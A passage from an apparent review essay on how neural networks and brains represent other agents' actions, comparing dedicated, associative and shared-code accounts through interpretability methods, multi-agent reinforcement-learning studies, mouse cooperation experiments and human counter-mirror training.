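The strict dedicated account predicts a double dissociation, in which silencing some units impairs only the network's responses to others' actions and silencing different units impairs only its own actions. The strict shared-code account predicts no dissociation, because removing the code for an action impairs both performing it and responding to it. The associative account allows a one-sided pattern, in which silencing the units for seeing an action impairs only responses to others, but silencing the units for doing it impairs the network's own actions and any response that depends on the link between seeing and doing.

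Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) report a similar contrast in *Decodability is Not Causality*, between the information a probe can decode and the information a model uses. They told a language model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, to answer factual questions deceptively with "True" or "False". They then split its activations into features and ranked these by how closely they matched a probe for truth, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 11 to 14 per cent of the top features appeared in both rankings.

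Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed 13 to 27 per cent of the answers, compared with 6 per cent for features that ranked high only for the probe and 1 per cent for random features. The probe's own output shifted more when the researchers removed the probe-only features. They also checked that the model still answered "True" or "False" every time, since they could learn little about specific features from a model that produced nonsense.

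Tiwari and colleagues selected the first group partly for its influence on the answer, so its larger effect is unsurprising. The difference also shrank on data not used for the ranking, where removing the first group changed 12.2 per cent of the answers and removing the probe-only group changed 8.5 per cent. The result is still a warning for research on observed actions, because researchers who silence the features a probe relies on most can miss the ones the network uses.

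### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces information instead of removing it. For example, two episodes might be identical except that the partner carries an onion in one and fetches a bowl in the other. We copy some of the network's activations from the bowl episode into the onion episode. If the network then responds as if its partner had fetched a bowl, the copied activations contain information about the partner's action that the network uses.

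To test for a shared code, we can take the activations from an episode in which the network's own cook fetched the bowl, and copy the action subspace but not the part that represents the actor. The shared-code account predicts that this changes the network's response to its partner in the same way. The associative account predicts the same change if seeing and doing are linked and the response depends on the link, but after counter-mirror training, the network should respond as if it had seen the other action. The dedicated account predicts no systematic change.

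A related method adds a vector to the activations. Bush and colleagues added the vectors their probes had learned, and this made the Sokoban agent take a longer route than it normally would in 90 to 99 per cent of the levels, depending on the layer. Random vectors of similar size did so in 28 to 34 per cent.

Researchers often don't know which subspace to copy. Distributed alignment search finds one by training it to produce the expected change in the output. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) investigates why subspaces found this way often have a larger effect than the whole state that contains them. In one language model, copying a single learned direction just before the output changed the model's judgement of a film review three times as much as copying the whole state.

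Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts of a network's state add up to the effect of the whole state. If the whole state has an effect of 1 and the learned direction has an effect of 3, the rest must have an effect of about −2. The direction looks powerful because the method leaves out activity that normally counteracts it. When they trained the subspace to match the effect of the whole state instead of rewarding larger effects, most of the excess disappeared. An unusually strong effect is therefore not better evidence that a learned subspace is the network's code for an action.

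Like ablation, patching can create activations that never occur naturally. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a circle of radius 1 that contains all natural states. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle. Grant and colleagues show that such a shift can be harmless if later layers ignore it, but that it can also produce the expected behaviour by activating a pathway the network doesn't normally use.

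Researchers disagree about how often this happens. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues attributed one case of successful patching to a dormant pathway, but Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues reject that interpretation. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) defends its own patching on the grounds that it looks for nearly independent subspaces rather than those with the largest effect. Independent subspaces should be easier to recombine without creating unnatural states. Copying own-action activity into an episode where only the partner acts is especially risky, because the network may never have been in a similar state.

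### Checkpoints

Checkpoints, which are copies of a network saved during training, show when a representation appears. Bush and colleagues saved a checkpoint after every million steps for the first 50 million and trained new probes on each. They also measured how many more levels each checkpoint could solve if it had to wait five steps before moving. The better the probes could read future moves, the more the agent benefited from the extra time. This fits with the agent using those representations to plan, but both measures could also have risen because the agent was improving in general.

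The three accounts predict different patterns in how the network comes to represent its partner's actions during training on the kitchen game. If training forms a dedicated circuit, a separate code for the partner's action should appear as the network begins to earn more reward by responding to that action. A learned link should strengthen as the network gains experience of correlated actions. A shared code should exist as soon as the network can distinguish the partner's actions.

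The agent's own choices affect the contingency, so researchers should record both the contingency and the overlap at each checkpoint. They also need to retrain the probe each time, since an old probe can fail just because the neural code has moved to other directions.

### The predictions compared

The table gives the strict predictions for a network that responds to its partner's actions and has often seen and performed matching actions together. A dagger (†) marks a prediction that at least two accounts share.

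| Method | Dedicated account | Associative account | Shared-code account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe for observed actions | Succeeds † | Succeeds † | Succeeds † |
| Cross-decoding | Fails | Succeeds † | Succeeds † |
| Subspace overlap | Low | High † | High † |
| Silencing units active only for observed actions | Impairs responses to others † | Impairs responses to others † | Has little effect on either |
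| Silencing units active for own actions | Impairs own actions only | Impairs both if responses use the link † | Impairs both † |
| Patching own-action activity into an observed action | No systematic effect | Changes the response if it uses the link † | Changes the response † |
| Checkpoints | Separate code appears when it starts to pay | Overlap grows with correlated experience | Overlap is present from the start |

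Most of these methods cannot distinguish a learned link from a shared code. Among tests of a trained network, the only one that can is silencing the units that respond only to observed actions, and its result depends on finding all of those units.

No test of a network at a single point in training can show how a representation formed, because the result depends only on the network's current weights and inputs. Suppose a unit responds equally to "I carry an onion" and "my partner carries an onion". The unit may have come to do this because the two actions usually happened together, or because both required the same response and the network had few spare units. If both histories lead to the same weights, every probe, ablation and patch gives the same result.

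Retraining a finished network can't fully tell the two accounts apart. Counter-mirror training can show that the link between observing an action and performing it can change, but gradient descent can also change a dedicated circuit if the circuit starts to cause errors. Checkpoints saved during training show the order in which things developed, but not why they did. To find the cause, researchers have to control the conditions under which the representation forms.

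### A two-by-two experiment

Counter-mirror training changes the correlation between seeing and doing, while the work of Mon-Williams and colleagues is mainly about when information about a partner is useful. An experiment on origins should vary both factors independently, starting with untrained networks each time. The two are hard to separate. If a network earns reward by responding to its partner, its own actions become correlated with the partner's. If the partner always does the same as the network, the network can infer the partner's action from its own without watching.

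A modified kitchen game could avoid both problems by using three kinds of round. In each round, a cook either carries an onion or fetches a bowl.

| Round | What happens | What the network has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | A coloured light gives the network's cook an order, and the partner acts at the same time | Carry out the order |
| Own | A number gives the order, and the partner is out of sight | Carry out the order, then remember it |
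| Partner | Only the partner acts, while the network's controls are off | Watch, and in some networks remember |

The joint rounds set the correlation between seeing an action and doing it. For half the networks, the partner always performs the action that the light signals, so the contingency is 1. For the other half, the partner chooses at random, so the contingency is 0. In both cases, watching the partner earns the network no extra reward, because the light already signals which action to take.

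The partner rounds determine whether a network benefits from knowing the partner's action. After a short delay, the network has to go to the left or the right counter. In some networks, a green signal means that left is correct for an onion and right for a bowl, and a red signal means the reverse. These networks can't plan their turn during the delay, so they have to remember the action. In the other networks, a lamp shows the correct counter. Remembering the partner's action therefore raises accuracy from 50 to 100 per cent with the signal and doesn't help with the lamp, whatever happens in the joint rounds. Own rounds end with the green or red signal in all networks.

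The orders have to take different forms because error-correcting rules divide credit among cues that predict the same action. Suppose the network learns to carry out orders from the correct answers, and we treat it as a single linear layer with no background cue and links that start at zero. If the light and the partner always agree, they split the credit, so the sight of an onion being carried ends up with a link of 0.5 to carrying an onion and 0 to fetching a bowl. With a random partner, that sight gets a link of 0.25 to each action. If the same light also appeared in the own rounds, it would predict the action by itself, and the specific link to the partner's action would fade.

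After training, researchers freeze the weights and make two measurements. First, they probe for the partner's action during the delay in partner rounds, when it is no longer visible. Second, they train a probe on the network's own actions in its own rounds and test it on the partner's actions as they happen. The two cooks need separate inputs, because otherwise the probe could transfer just because the inputs are similar. The accounts predict the following results. Daggers again mark those that at least two accounts share.

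| Partner in joint rounds | Does knowing the action pay? | Dedicated account | Associative account | Shared-code account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same action | Yes | Remembered, no transfer | Remembered, transfer † | Remembered, transfer † |
| Same action | No | Not remembered, no transfer † | Not remembered, transfer | Not remembered, no transfer † |
| Random action | Yes | Remembered, no transfer † | Remembered, no transfer † | Remembered, transfer |
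| Random action | No | Not remembered, no transfer † | Not remembered, no transfer † | Not remembered, no transfer † |

The associative account predicts that transfer will follow the correlation, the shared-code account predicts that it will follow the reward, and the dedicated account predicts no transfer in any of the four conditions. The second and third rows are the most informative because the correlation and the reward are opposed there, so the first two accounts predict opposite results.

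The results may well be mixed. If the transfer scores from top to bottom were 90, 70, 70 and 50 per cent, the correlation and the reward would each have added 20 points. Each condition needs many networks with different random starting weights, because artificial networks contain so little noise that a tiny accidental overlap can push a single network's transfer score close to 0 or 100 per cent.

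Ablation would show whether the network uses the overlap. In the first row, researchers could silence the directions that distinguish the network's own actions and test its memory in both own and partner rounds. This should impair both memories if the two actions share a code, but leave memory of the partner's action intact if the link is just a by-product of the joint rounds. However, the network might have learned to use the link to remember its partner's actions. Both memories would then be impaired, and only the third row could distinguish a link from a shared code. If the codes are separate, silencing each in turn should impair only the corresponding memory, a double dissociation.

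In the second row, the network has no reason to remember the partner's action, so researchers can't use memory to test whether a link affects behaviour. But they could add joint rounds in which the partner does the opposite of what the light signals the network to do. A link between seeing and doing should then cause mistakes, and silencing the units that carry it should make the network respond correctly to the light more often.

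## Reinforcement-learning agents that model their partners

Mon-Williams and colleagues covered part of the two-by-two design in their kitchen experiments. They varied whether an agent could benefit from knowing its partner's abilities and whether it had trained with more than one partner. If exposure to other agents is enough for a network to represent them, removing that benefit should have little effect on those representations.

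### Partners of different speeds

The researchers built each partner from two pretrained networks, one for preparing ingredients and one for serving soup. A partner's speed at a job depended on how many time steps it had to wait between actions. In training, the wait for each job was 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 or 9 steps, which allows 36 combinations. In tests, it was 0, 2, 3, 8 or 10 steps. The agent always waited two steps. It could set its partner's job at any time, so it could get more reward by finding out which job its partner did faster.

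Recurrent agents trained with varied partners delivered more soup than either agents without memory or recurrent agents trained with a single partner. They also assigned jobs more sensibly. The faster a partner was at one job compared with the other, the more time it spent on that job.

The researchers recorded agents' hidden states with 46 partners in five kitchen layouts, with 20 episodes for each combination. They trained each probe on 16 of each partner's 20 episodes and used the other four to test whether it could classify the partner's speed at one of the jobs. At the start of an episode, the probe did no better than one trained on random numbers. Its accuracy rose as the agent spent time with its partner, by an amount that depended on how the agent had been trained.

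| Partners in training | Can the agent direct its partner? | Information about the partner's speed |
|---|---|---|
| Varied | Yes | Most |
| One | Yes | Less |
| Varied | No | Least |

The agents in the first and last rows met the same range of partners, so exposure can't explain the difference between them. Agents that couldn't direct their partners even encoded less about them than agents that had met only one partner.

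The middle row is odd because an agent trained with a single partner doesn't need to tell partners apart. Its hidden states may simply have tracked the soup, which is ready sooner with a fast partner. Mon-Williams and colleagues report no baseline probe on the raw observations, which would show how much information about the partner those observations already contain.

In the last row, the agent couldn't direct its partner, which changed jobs halfway through so that the agent could see it do both. Before the change, the agent had no direct evidence of its partner's speed at the second job, so a probe for that speed would do badly whatever the agent had learned in training. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because these agents' hidden states also showed the least structure in two-dimensional maps of the last 50 steps, when the agents had seen both jobs.

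Letting the agent direct its partner changes how useful it is to know the partner's speed. It also creates a contingency between the agent's actions and the ones it observes, because the agent orders its partner to serve and then sees it serve. The experiment therefore changed usefulness and contingency together, which the two-by-two design would avoid. But the contingency would be much the same for a fast partner and a slow one, so it doesn't explain why the hidden states carried more information about speed.

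Usefulness is the better explanation, and an observation from the appendix supports it. When the researchers made the agent faster, it learned a policy that ignored its partner's abilities, presumably because it could do most of the work itself. This favours the dedicated and shared-code accounts over the associative one. But it doesn't show whether the agent uses a dedicated circuit or a shared code, since the probes read the partner's speed from the whole hidden state and nobody compared that representation with a code for the agent's own speed or actions.

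The comparison also rests on few networks. Mon-Williams and colleagues trained each agent from five random starting points in each layout and kept the version with the highest reward. Thousands of test episodes give precise results for those selected agents, but little evidence of how much agents trained in the same way would differ.

### Does the agent use what it encodes?

In a second experiment, the agent's partner was fast at preparing ingredients and slow at serving for the first 300 of an episode's 600 steps, and then the two speeds swapped. Soup production fell and then recovered in all three layouts tested. The agent moved its partner mostly to serving, and the agent's hidden states came to resemble those from episodes in which the partner was a fast server throughout.

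The agent couldn't have reassigned the jobs correctly without using some information about its partner. It is less certain that the agent used the information the probes read, because the hidden state also has to contain the agent's next order. If the agent sends fast servers to serve, a probe can learn to read "fast at serving" from the order, even if the evidence behind that decision is stored in other directions.

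Only an intervention could settle this, and Mon-Williams and colleagues didn't change the hidden state in any of their experiments. For future work, they suggest starting an episode with the hidden state from the end of an earlier one, which would be a form of activation patching. If an agent received the memory of a fast server and then met a slow one, it should at first send the slow partner to serve. Copying only the directions that the probe uses would be a stricter test.

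In the third experiment, the agents were "blind" and never saw their partner. They received only their own position, the direction they faced and what they were holding. The partner only prepared ingredients, and the researchers varied its competence by making it act at random for a fraction of the time, which in tests was 0, 5, 10, 90, 95 or 100 per cent.

Blind agents that trained with varied partners delivered 9.43 soups per episode on average. Those that trained with one partner delivered 5.8, and those without memory delivered 1.08. Mon-Williams and colleagues conclude that the blind agents developed internal representations of their partners, but they report only performance for this experiment and no probe.

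The lowest score is weak evidence about whether the agent models its partners, because a blind cook needs memory for almost everything, including whether it has already put an onion in the pot. The difference between 9.43 and 5.8 is more relevant. The agent may have inferred how competent its partner was and adjusted. But training with unreliable partners could also teach an agent to do most of the work itself whoever it is with, and such an agent would beat one that had learned to rely on a particular partner. Separate scores for the good and bad partners, or a record of how often the agent fetched ingredients with each, would help distinguish these explanations.

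If the blind agents do represent their partners, the usual associative account can't explain it. These agents never saw another agent act, so they couldn't have learned to link seeing an action with performing it. They could only learn about a partner from the effects of its actions, such as whether there was soup to collect when they reached the pot.

### Following an expert

A team at DeepMind had studied a more direct use of another agent's actions in *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022). Its agents moved through simulated landscapes and had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from task to task. They earned a point for each correct sphere and lost one for each mistake. With n spheres, the chance of guessing a correct order is 2/(n − 1)!, or one in 12 for five spheres. An expert that knew the order was sometimes present, and an agent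 could avoid a lot of trial and error by following it.

The expert left during some episodes, so the agents did better if they remembered the route as well as following the expert. After training, the agents could follow a human player in a landscape they had never seen and then repeat the route alone.

An agent might perform better near an expert without learning from it, for instance if the expert's presence made it explore more. The team ruled this out with a method from research on animal imitation. Every order could be completed in either direction for the same reward, and the expert demonstrated only one direction. The agents consistently chose the direction they had seen.

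The paper also argues that watching others is useful only under some conditions. Suppose an agent sees the complete state of its environment and learns the value of each action in each state separately, as if filling in a table. If the expert's behaviour doesn't affect the rewards, an action has the same value in any two states that differ only in what the expert is doing, so reward can't teach the agent to copy the expert. In the landscape task, however, the agent couldn't see the correct order, so the expert's movements provided information it couldn't get elsewhere. The agent also used a network rather than a table, so what it learned in one state affected others.

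By this argument, an agent could watch experts indefinitely and learn nothing from them if it could already see everything they knew. This agrees with the kitchen result. However, the agents' training is a poor test of whether usefulness is enough to produce a representation, because the designers also trained the network to predict where the nearest other player was, to direct its attention to the expert. At least part of what the network represented about other players therefore came from this added objective. These agents are closer to systems with a built-in module than to the cooking agents of Mon-Williams and colleagues, even though they needed the prediction only in training.

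The team found individual neurons in a trained network that encoded social information and the state of the goals. One, the "social neuron", encodes whether an expert is present, which would help an agent choose between following the expert and relying on memory. But the neuron could signal an expert's presence without representing its actions, such as whether it turns left or right. Silencing the neuron during a demonstration would show whether the agent relies on it to follow the expert.

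The agents' behaviour fits the associative account better than the neuron does, because the agents learned to turn an observed action into one of their own. The team calls this skill a "cognitive gadget", a term from Heyes, who proposed associative sequence learning. But the team argues that the agent learns to reproduce the expert's behaviour because doing so increases its reward, whereas in Heyes's theory, a correlation between seeing and doing is enough.

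### Activity that two networks have in common

Zhang, Phi and colleagues (2025), in *Inter-brain neural dynamics in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, compared the activity of two interacting individuals, first in mice and then in artificial agents. They divided each individual's activity into a "shared" subspace, which varies together with the other's activity, and a "unique" one. "Shared" here means common to two networks, whereas in the shared-code account it means common to one network's own and observed actions.

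To find the shared subspace, the researchers arranged each network's activity in a table, X for one and Y for the other, with a row for each moment and a column for each unit. After scaling every unit to the same mean and variance, they calculated how strongly each unit in one network varied with each unit in the other, and decomposed the result:

XᵀY = W_X Δ W_Yᵀ.

The first column of W_X is a direction in the first network, and the first column of W_Y is the direction in the second network that varies with it most strongly. Each later pair of columns contains the next strongest pair of directions, and Δ lists the strength of each pair.

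Suppose the first network has only two units, A and B, and the second has only C and D. A and C have a correlation of 0.8, while B and D vary independently of everything else. The first pair of directions is then A and C. B belongs to the first network's unique subspace and D to the second's. In larger networks, each direction usually combines many units.

Some pairs of directions will seem related by chance, especially when activity changes slowly. The researchers therefore shifted one recording in time against the other by 10,000 random amounts. They counted a pair as shared only if both its strength and its correlation exceeded those in 97.5 per cent of the shifted versions. The remaining activity made up the unique subspace.

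Researchers recorded from the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex of mice, an area involved in social behaviour. The neural activity of two mice had several shared dimensions when they interacted freely, but none when a divider separated them. These dimensions accounted for about 30 per cent of the variance in inhibitory neurons, but only about 5 per cent in excitatory ones.

The artificial agents were a "chaser" and an "explorer" on a grid of 10 × 10 tiles. Both earned reward for visiting new tiles, and the chaser also earned reward for colliding with the explorer. Each had its own recurrent network of 256 units and could see its partner only within a square of 7 × 7 tiles. The researchers trained ten pairs in this game. They trained ten more in a "non-social" version, where the agents received no special rewards for collisions and could not see each other.

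After training, the social agents had significantly more shared dimensions than the non-social ones. Classifiers could also decode from a social agent's activity, but not from a non-social agent's, whether it had collided with its partner and whether the partner was approaching or escaping.

Non-social agents had no reason to represent their partner and couldn't see it, so the basic comparison can't separate the effect of usefulness from that of exposure. Zhang and colleagues addressed this by letting non-social agents see their partner, and still found almost no shared dimensions. The strength of this evidence depends on whether the agents could see their partner during training. The methods mention recalculating the shared subspace but not retraining the agents. If they weren't retrained, the weights from the new inputs had never helped to earn a reward, and the training procedure included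 a penalty that shrinks unused weights towards zero. The agents may therefore still have received almost no information about their partner.

Chasers and explorers make a better comparison. If both agents see equally far in every direction, they see each other at exactly the same times. Yet the partner's behaviour explained more of the activity in chasers than in explorers, including in new agents trained with different rewards. Chasers represented their partner more strongly as training went on, and those with a stronger representation collided with the explorer more often. The difference between the roles supports the idea that agents represent a partner more strongly when doing so is useful, although it doesn't show that chasers have a separate circuit for their partner.

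### Two agents in the same situation

Two networks' activity can be correlated without either representing the other agent. For instance, if a chaser's network and an explorer's network both track the distance between the two agents, their activity will rise and fall together. Activity in two animals' brains can also be similar because the animals are doing similar things, as Safaie, Chang and colleagues (2023) report in *Preserved neural dynamics across animals performing similar behaviour*.

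Shifting the recordings in time doesn't solve this problem. After the shift, one network's activity no longer lines up with the other's or with the distance at that moment, so the correlation would disappear even if distance were the only thing the two networks had in common.

Partial correlation is more helpful, since it estimates how strongly two things are related once a third has been taken into account. If x and y are the activity of one unit in each network and z is the distance, then

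partial correlation = (r_xy − r_xz r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)),

where r_xy is the ordinary correlation between x and y. Suppose each unit has a correlation of 0.8 with distance. If they have nothing else in common, their correlation with each other will be 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which looks impressive, but the partial correlation is 0. If they instead have a correlation of 0.8 with each other, the partial correlation is 0.16 / 0.36, or 0.44, so distance doesn't explain everything. But the calculation can also remove too much, because the distance changes when the explorer moves. A chaser that tracks it already knows something about what its partner is doing.

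Zhang and colleagues found that activity was not significantly correlated between mice from different pairs, so being in the same kind of experiment did not explain the correlation within pairs. In the artificial agents, shared dimensions did not arise just because the two agents took the same actions. The researchers also predicted each agent's activity from its own behaviour and its partner's, then shifted only the partner's behaviour in time. This made the predictions worse for social agents, so their activity contained information about the partner that their own behaviour could not provide.

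These checks make it unlikely that the social agents' networks reflected only their own actions. They are less conclusive about whether the networks represented the partner's actions, because the researchers counted the partner's position as part of its behaviour. A chaser whose network represented only the explorer's position would pass the test. Researchers could distinguish position from action by comparing moments when the agents occupy the same pair of tiles but the explorer has arrived from different sides. The network's state would differ between these moments if it represented the explorer's last move, but not if it represented only positions.

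The mouse recordings show roughly how information about self and partner is arranged. The unique subspace mainly reflected the animal's own behaviour, while the shared subspace reflected both animals' behaviour, including partner actions not coordinated with the animal's own movements. Largely different neurons contributed to the main shared dimension and the main unique one, and the same was true of units in artificial agents. There seems to be some specialisation, but the neurons that carry information about the partner also carry information about the self, which doesn't fit the strict dedicated-circuit account.

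### Removing the shared dimensions

Researchers can't yet remove a particular set of dimensions from a mouse's brain, but in an artificial network it takes one line of algebra. If h is the chaser's activity and the columns of P are its ten strongest shared directions, then

h′ = (I − PPᵀ)h

is the same activity without them. Zhang and colleagues used h′ instead of h when the chaser chose its next move. The chaser then collided with the explorer less often, kept it in view for less of the time and stayed further away from it.

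Any large change to a network's activity might make an agent worse at its task. As a control, the researchers removed 25 random directions that did not overlap with the shared ones but accounted for a similar amount of variance. This caused no significant decline in performance. The effect of removing the shared directions therefore depended on which directions were removed, not just on how much activity was removed.

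The control matched the amount of activity removed, but not how much of that activity affects the chaser's choices. The network scores the four possible moves by multiplying its activity, h, by a weight matrix, W. Removing directions P changes these scores by −WPPᵀh. If W gives larger weights to the shared directions than to the random ones, removing the shared directions will change the scores more, even when the variance removed is the same. The shared directions are likely to have larger weights, because a chaser's moves depend heavily on where the explorer is. A stricter control would remove directions that are unrelated to the partner but change the scores by the same amount.

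All three measures of performance also concern the partner. A chaser that had become generally clumsy would collide less often, lose sight of the explorer and fall behind. Discovering new tiles as quickly as before would point to a specific problem with responding to its partner. A double dissociation would also require directions whose removal slows exploration but leaves the chase intact. The experiment shows that the chaser used the shared dimensions, and it is the strongest evidence of use among these studies. But the strict shared-code account could explain the same result if the removed directions also served the chaser's own movements.

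### Waiting for a partner

Two of the researchers, Jonathan Kao and Weizhe Hong, went on to study cooperation in *Neural basis of cooperative behavior in biological and artificial intelligence systems* (Jiang, Gu and colleagues, 2026). Two mice on either side of a transparent divider received water only if both poked their noses into a port at nearly the same time. The time allowed between pokes shrank from three seconds to 0.75 seconds over the course of training. After training, 76 per cent of the pairs succeeded more often than chance, and the mice had learned to wait at the port until their partner arrived.

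In one of the study's controls, an opaque divider hid the partner, and coordination got worse and waiting almost disappeared. In another, each mouse received water for its own pokes, whatever the other did. The two could still see each other but coordinated no better than chance, so seeing a partner was evidently not enough to produce coordination.

In the last control, one mouse received water whenever it poked, while the second received water only if it poked at the same time as the first. The second mouse had good reason to watch its partner, but it also did no better than chance. The first mouse had no reason to wait, and the second had only 0.75 seconds to notice a poke and make its own. Jiang and colleagues take this result as evidence that successful pairs do more than copy each other. The result also suggests that usefulness has limits as an explanation, since knowing what a partner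 is doing helps little when there is too little time to respond. However, these controls measured behaviour, and a mouse could represent its partner's actions without managing to match them.

Jiang and colleagues also recorded 12,798 neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex of 34 mice. Many responded when a mouse approached its partner's side, waited or interacted across the divider. They were not active when a mouse made similar movements behind the opaque divider, so they weren't simply encoding the movements. The area also represented the partner's location, especially when the mouse had to decide whether to poke. Silencing the area made the mice less successful and their timing less precise.

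Artificial agents trained on a similar task also learned to wait when their partner was far away. Units encoding the decisions to "hold" or "proceed" emerged in their networks during training, and disrupting those units impaired cooperation. UCLA Health's *Study reveals how mice and AI learn to cooperate* presents this as confirmation that specialised circuits drive cooperation in both brains and machines.

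That may be true of the agents' decisions, but it doesn't follow that it is true of their representation of the partner. Holding and proceeding are the agent's own actions. An agent that can no longer hold will arrive too early even if it represents its partner's position accurately. To show that a circuit is specialised for the partner's actions, an experiment would have to disrupt the information about the partner that reaches the decision units while leaving those units intact.

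The same caution applies to *Learning to work with others*, a UCLA dissertation that also used recurrent agents trained on the nose-poke task. Silencing the units associated with waiting affected behaviour differently from silencing those associated with starting to move. This is a sign of specialisation, but it compares two of the agent's own decisions rather than the agent's actions with its partner's.

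Another experiment in the dissertation found something closer to a dedicated circuit. It used agents with two attention heads, components that select which parts of the visual input to pass on. Training assigned neither head a role, but one came to focus on the partner and the other on the rest of the environment. These agents did better with new partners and surroundings than agents with only one head. However, the design, which was inspired by the brain's separate processing of self and partner, made this division easy by providing two channels from the start. The heads also separated the partner from the environment, not from the agent itself, so later parts of the network could still use the same units for the partner's moves and the agent's own.

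## Whether retraining reverses the link between seeing and doing

Counter-mirror training tests the associative account more directly than the studies of reinforcement-learning agents did. Psychologists have tried it on adults, who already find a movement easier to perform when they see the same movement. If this link comes from experience, training people to perform one movement when they see a different one should weaken or reverse it.

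### Index and little fingers

*Sensorimotor Learning Configures the Human Mirror System* (Catmur, Walsh and Heyes, 2007) measured the link with transcranial magnetic stimulation. A magnetic pulse over the hand area of the motor cortex makes hand muscles twitch. A muscle twitches more if the motor system is already preparing to use it, so the size of the twitch shows how strongly seeing a movement excites the muscle that would perform it.

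The researchers recorded from two muscles, one that moves the index finger sideways and one that does the same for the little finger. Before training, each muscle twitched more when participants watched a video of the movement it performs. One video being more striking can't explain this pattern, because a striking video should affect both muscles in the same way. Recording from only one muscle would not have ruled out that explanation.

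Catmur and colleagues tested 44 people, selected the 16 with the clearest effect, and divided them at random into two groups. One group moved the same finger as the hand on the screen. The other, the counter-mirror group, moved the index finger when they saw a little finger move, and vice versa. Each group completed 864 trials in one session. The counter-mirror group took 450 milliseconds to respond on average, compared with 275 in the other group, but it got faster with practice.

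A day later, the participants watched the movements again without copying them. In the counter-mirror group, the index-finger muscle now twitched more when participants saw a little finger move, and the little-finger muscle twitched more when they saw an index finger move. The other group's pattern had not changed. Both groups had seen and performed each movement equally often, so the difference must come from how the movements were paired.

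Selecting people who show a strong effect usually means that part of the effect is luck and will shrink when measured again. But that should have happened in both groups, and it can't reverse an effect. A more serious limitation is that the reported tests show only that the pattern changed between sessions, and don't separately show that the eight people in the counter-mirror group ended up with a reversed pattern rather than none.

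### Hands, feet and coloured shapes

In *Through the looking glass*, Catmur, Gillmeister and colleagues (2008) looked for a similar reversal with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks neural activity through changes in blood oxygen. Twenty people trained for three days, with 384 trials a day. Half raised a hand when they saw a raised hand and a foot when they saw a raised foot. The other half raised a foot when they saw a raised hand and a hand when they saw a raised foot. The next day, they all watched hand and foot movements in the scanner without responding, then performed various other hand and foot movements on written instructions.

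The researchers picked four points in the premotor and parietal cortex that were active both when the first group watched actions and when it performed them. At all four, the first group responded more strongly to the sight of hands, while the counter-mirror group responded more strongly to the sight of feet. Because these areas normally respond more to hand actions than to foot actions, the researchers suggest that training had linked neurons for performing hand actions to the sight of a foot.

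The participants were not scanned before training, so the reversal is a difference between two groups of ten people rather than a measured change in any individual. Brain imaging also cannot show whether individual cells changed their response or different cells became active.

*fMRI Evidence of 'Mirror' Responses to Geometric Shapes* (Press, Catmur and colleagues, 2012) tested whether training could link an action to something that isn't an action. Twenty-one people learned to make one of four gestures, such as pointing or making a fist, in response to a green circle, a red square, a yellow hexagon or a blue triangle. They completed about 1,800 trials over two days, with their hand hidden behind a screen.

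The test relied on adaptation, the tendency of a brain area to respond less if the same neurons have just been active. Participants alternated between seeing shapes and making gestures in one scan, and between seeing shapes and watching videos of gestures in the other. If a participant had learned to point when they saw a circle, for example, part of the ventral premotor cortex and part of the parietal cortex responded less to a video of pointing after a circle than after another shape.

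Because the participants couldn't see their own hands during training, they could not have learned to associate the circle with the sight of pointing. Press and colleagues conclude that the circle had become linked to neurons that already responded to both performing and seeing the gesture.

Another explanation is that participants linked the shapes to the gestures through words. Someone who has learned that a circle means "point" might think of that word when seeing either a circle or a pointing hand. The premotor region in question overlaps with areas involved in language, and the first scan used written words such as "point" and "fist" to tell participants which gesture to make. Press and colleagues reply that neurons that are active both when a person performs an action and when that person sees it count as a mirror representation, whatever else they respond to. That may be a fair use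 of the term, but a link that depends on words would be weak evidence about mirror neurons in monkeys or about infants who can't yet talk.

### Red and blue surroundings

If counter-mirror training overwrote the old link, its effect should carry over to new surroundings. In *Contextual Modulation of Mirror and Countermirror Sensorimotor Associations*, Cook, Dickinson and Heyes (2012) trained 16 people to open their hand when they saw a hand close, and to close it when they saw a hand open. Half trained in red surroundings and half in blue. The lighting, screen background and armrest cover all changed with the colour.

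The researchers measured automatic imitation in both settings before and after training. In the setting where people had trained, the time they saved by making the movement they saw fell from 26.9 to 12.6 milliseconds. In the other setting, it fell only from 25.5 to 20.1 milliseconds, which could be due to chance. A direct comparison confirmed that the reduction was larger in the training setting.

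In a second experiment, 16 other people learned to open or close their hand in response to grey shapes, which had no earlier connection with either movement. This time the surroundings made no difference. The rats whose response to a tone depended on the chamber showed a similar pattern. An animal's first learning about a stimulus tends to carry over to new places, whereas later learning that conflicts with it tends to be limited to the place where it happened.

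So the matching link at least partly survived the training, and its effect on behaviour varied with the surroundings. The reversal in the finger experiment may have been similarly limited. Catmur and colleagues used the same videos for training and testing, and did not test whether the new pattern held elsewhere.

### The dispute over timing

A link that survives retraining might also show up just after a movement appears, before the newly learned response takes over. To look for it, Barchiesi and Cattaneo (2013), in *Early and late motor responses to action observation*, used magnetic pulses to make people's hands move and recorded how the hands accelerated. They gave the pulses at several moments between 100 and 320 milliseconds after an observed action began. Before training, the evoked movements mirrored the observed action at 250 and 320 milliseconds. After people had trained to do the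 opposite, the movements still mirrored the action at 250 milliseconds and had changed only at 320.

Barchiesi and Cattaneo concluded that different mechanisms produce the automatic mirror response and the newly learned one. The 2007 finger experiment could not have detected this difference, because its pulses came 0, 320 or 640 milliseconds after the movement.

*Timecourse of mirror and counter-mirror effects measured with transcranial magnetic stimulation* (Cavallo, Heyes and colleagues, 2013) therefore repeated the finger experiment with more closely spaced pulses. In 14 people without special training, the matching effect was absent at 100 and 150 milliseconds and present at 200, 250 and 300. The researchers then measured the responses of another 18 people before and after 840 counter-mirror trials. Training changed the effect at 200, 250 and 320 milliseconds, with no significant difference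 between the three times.

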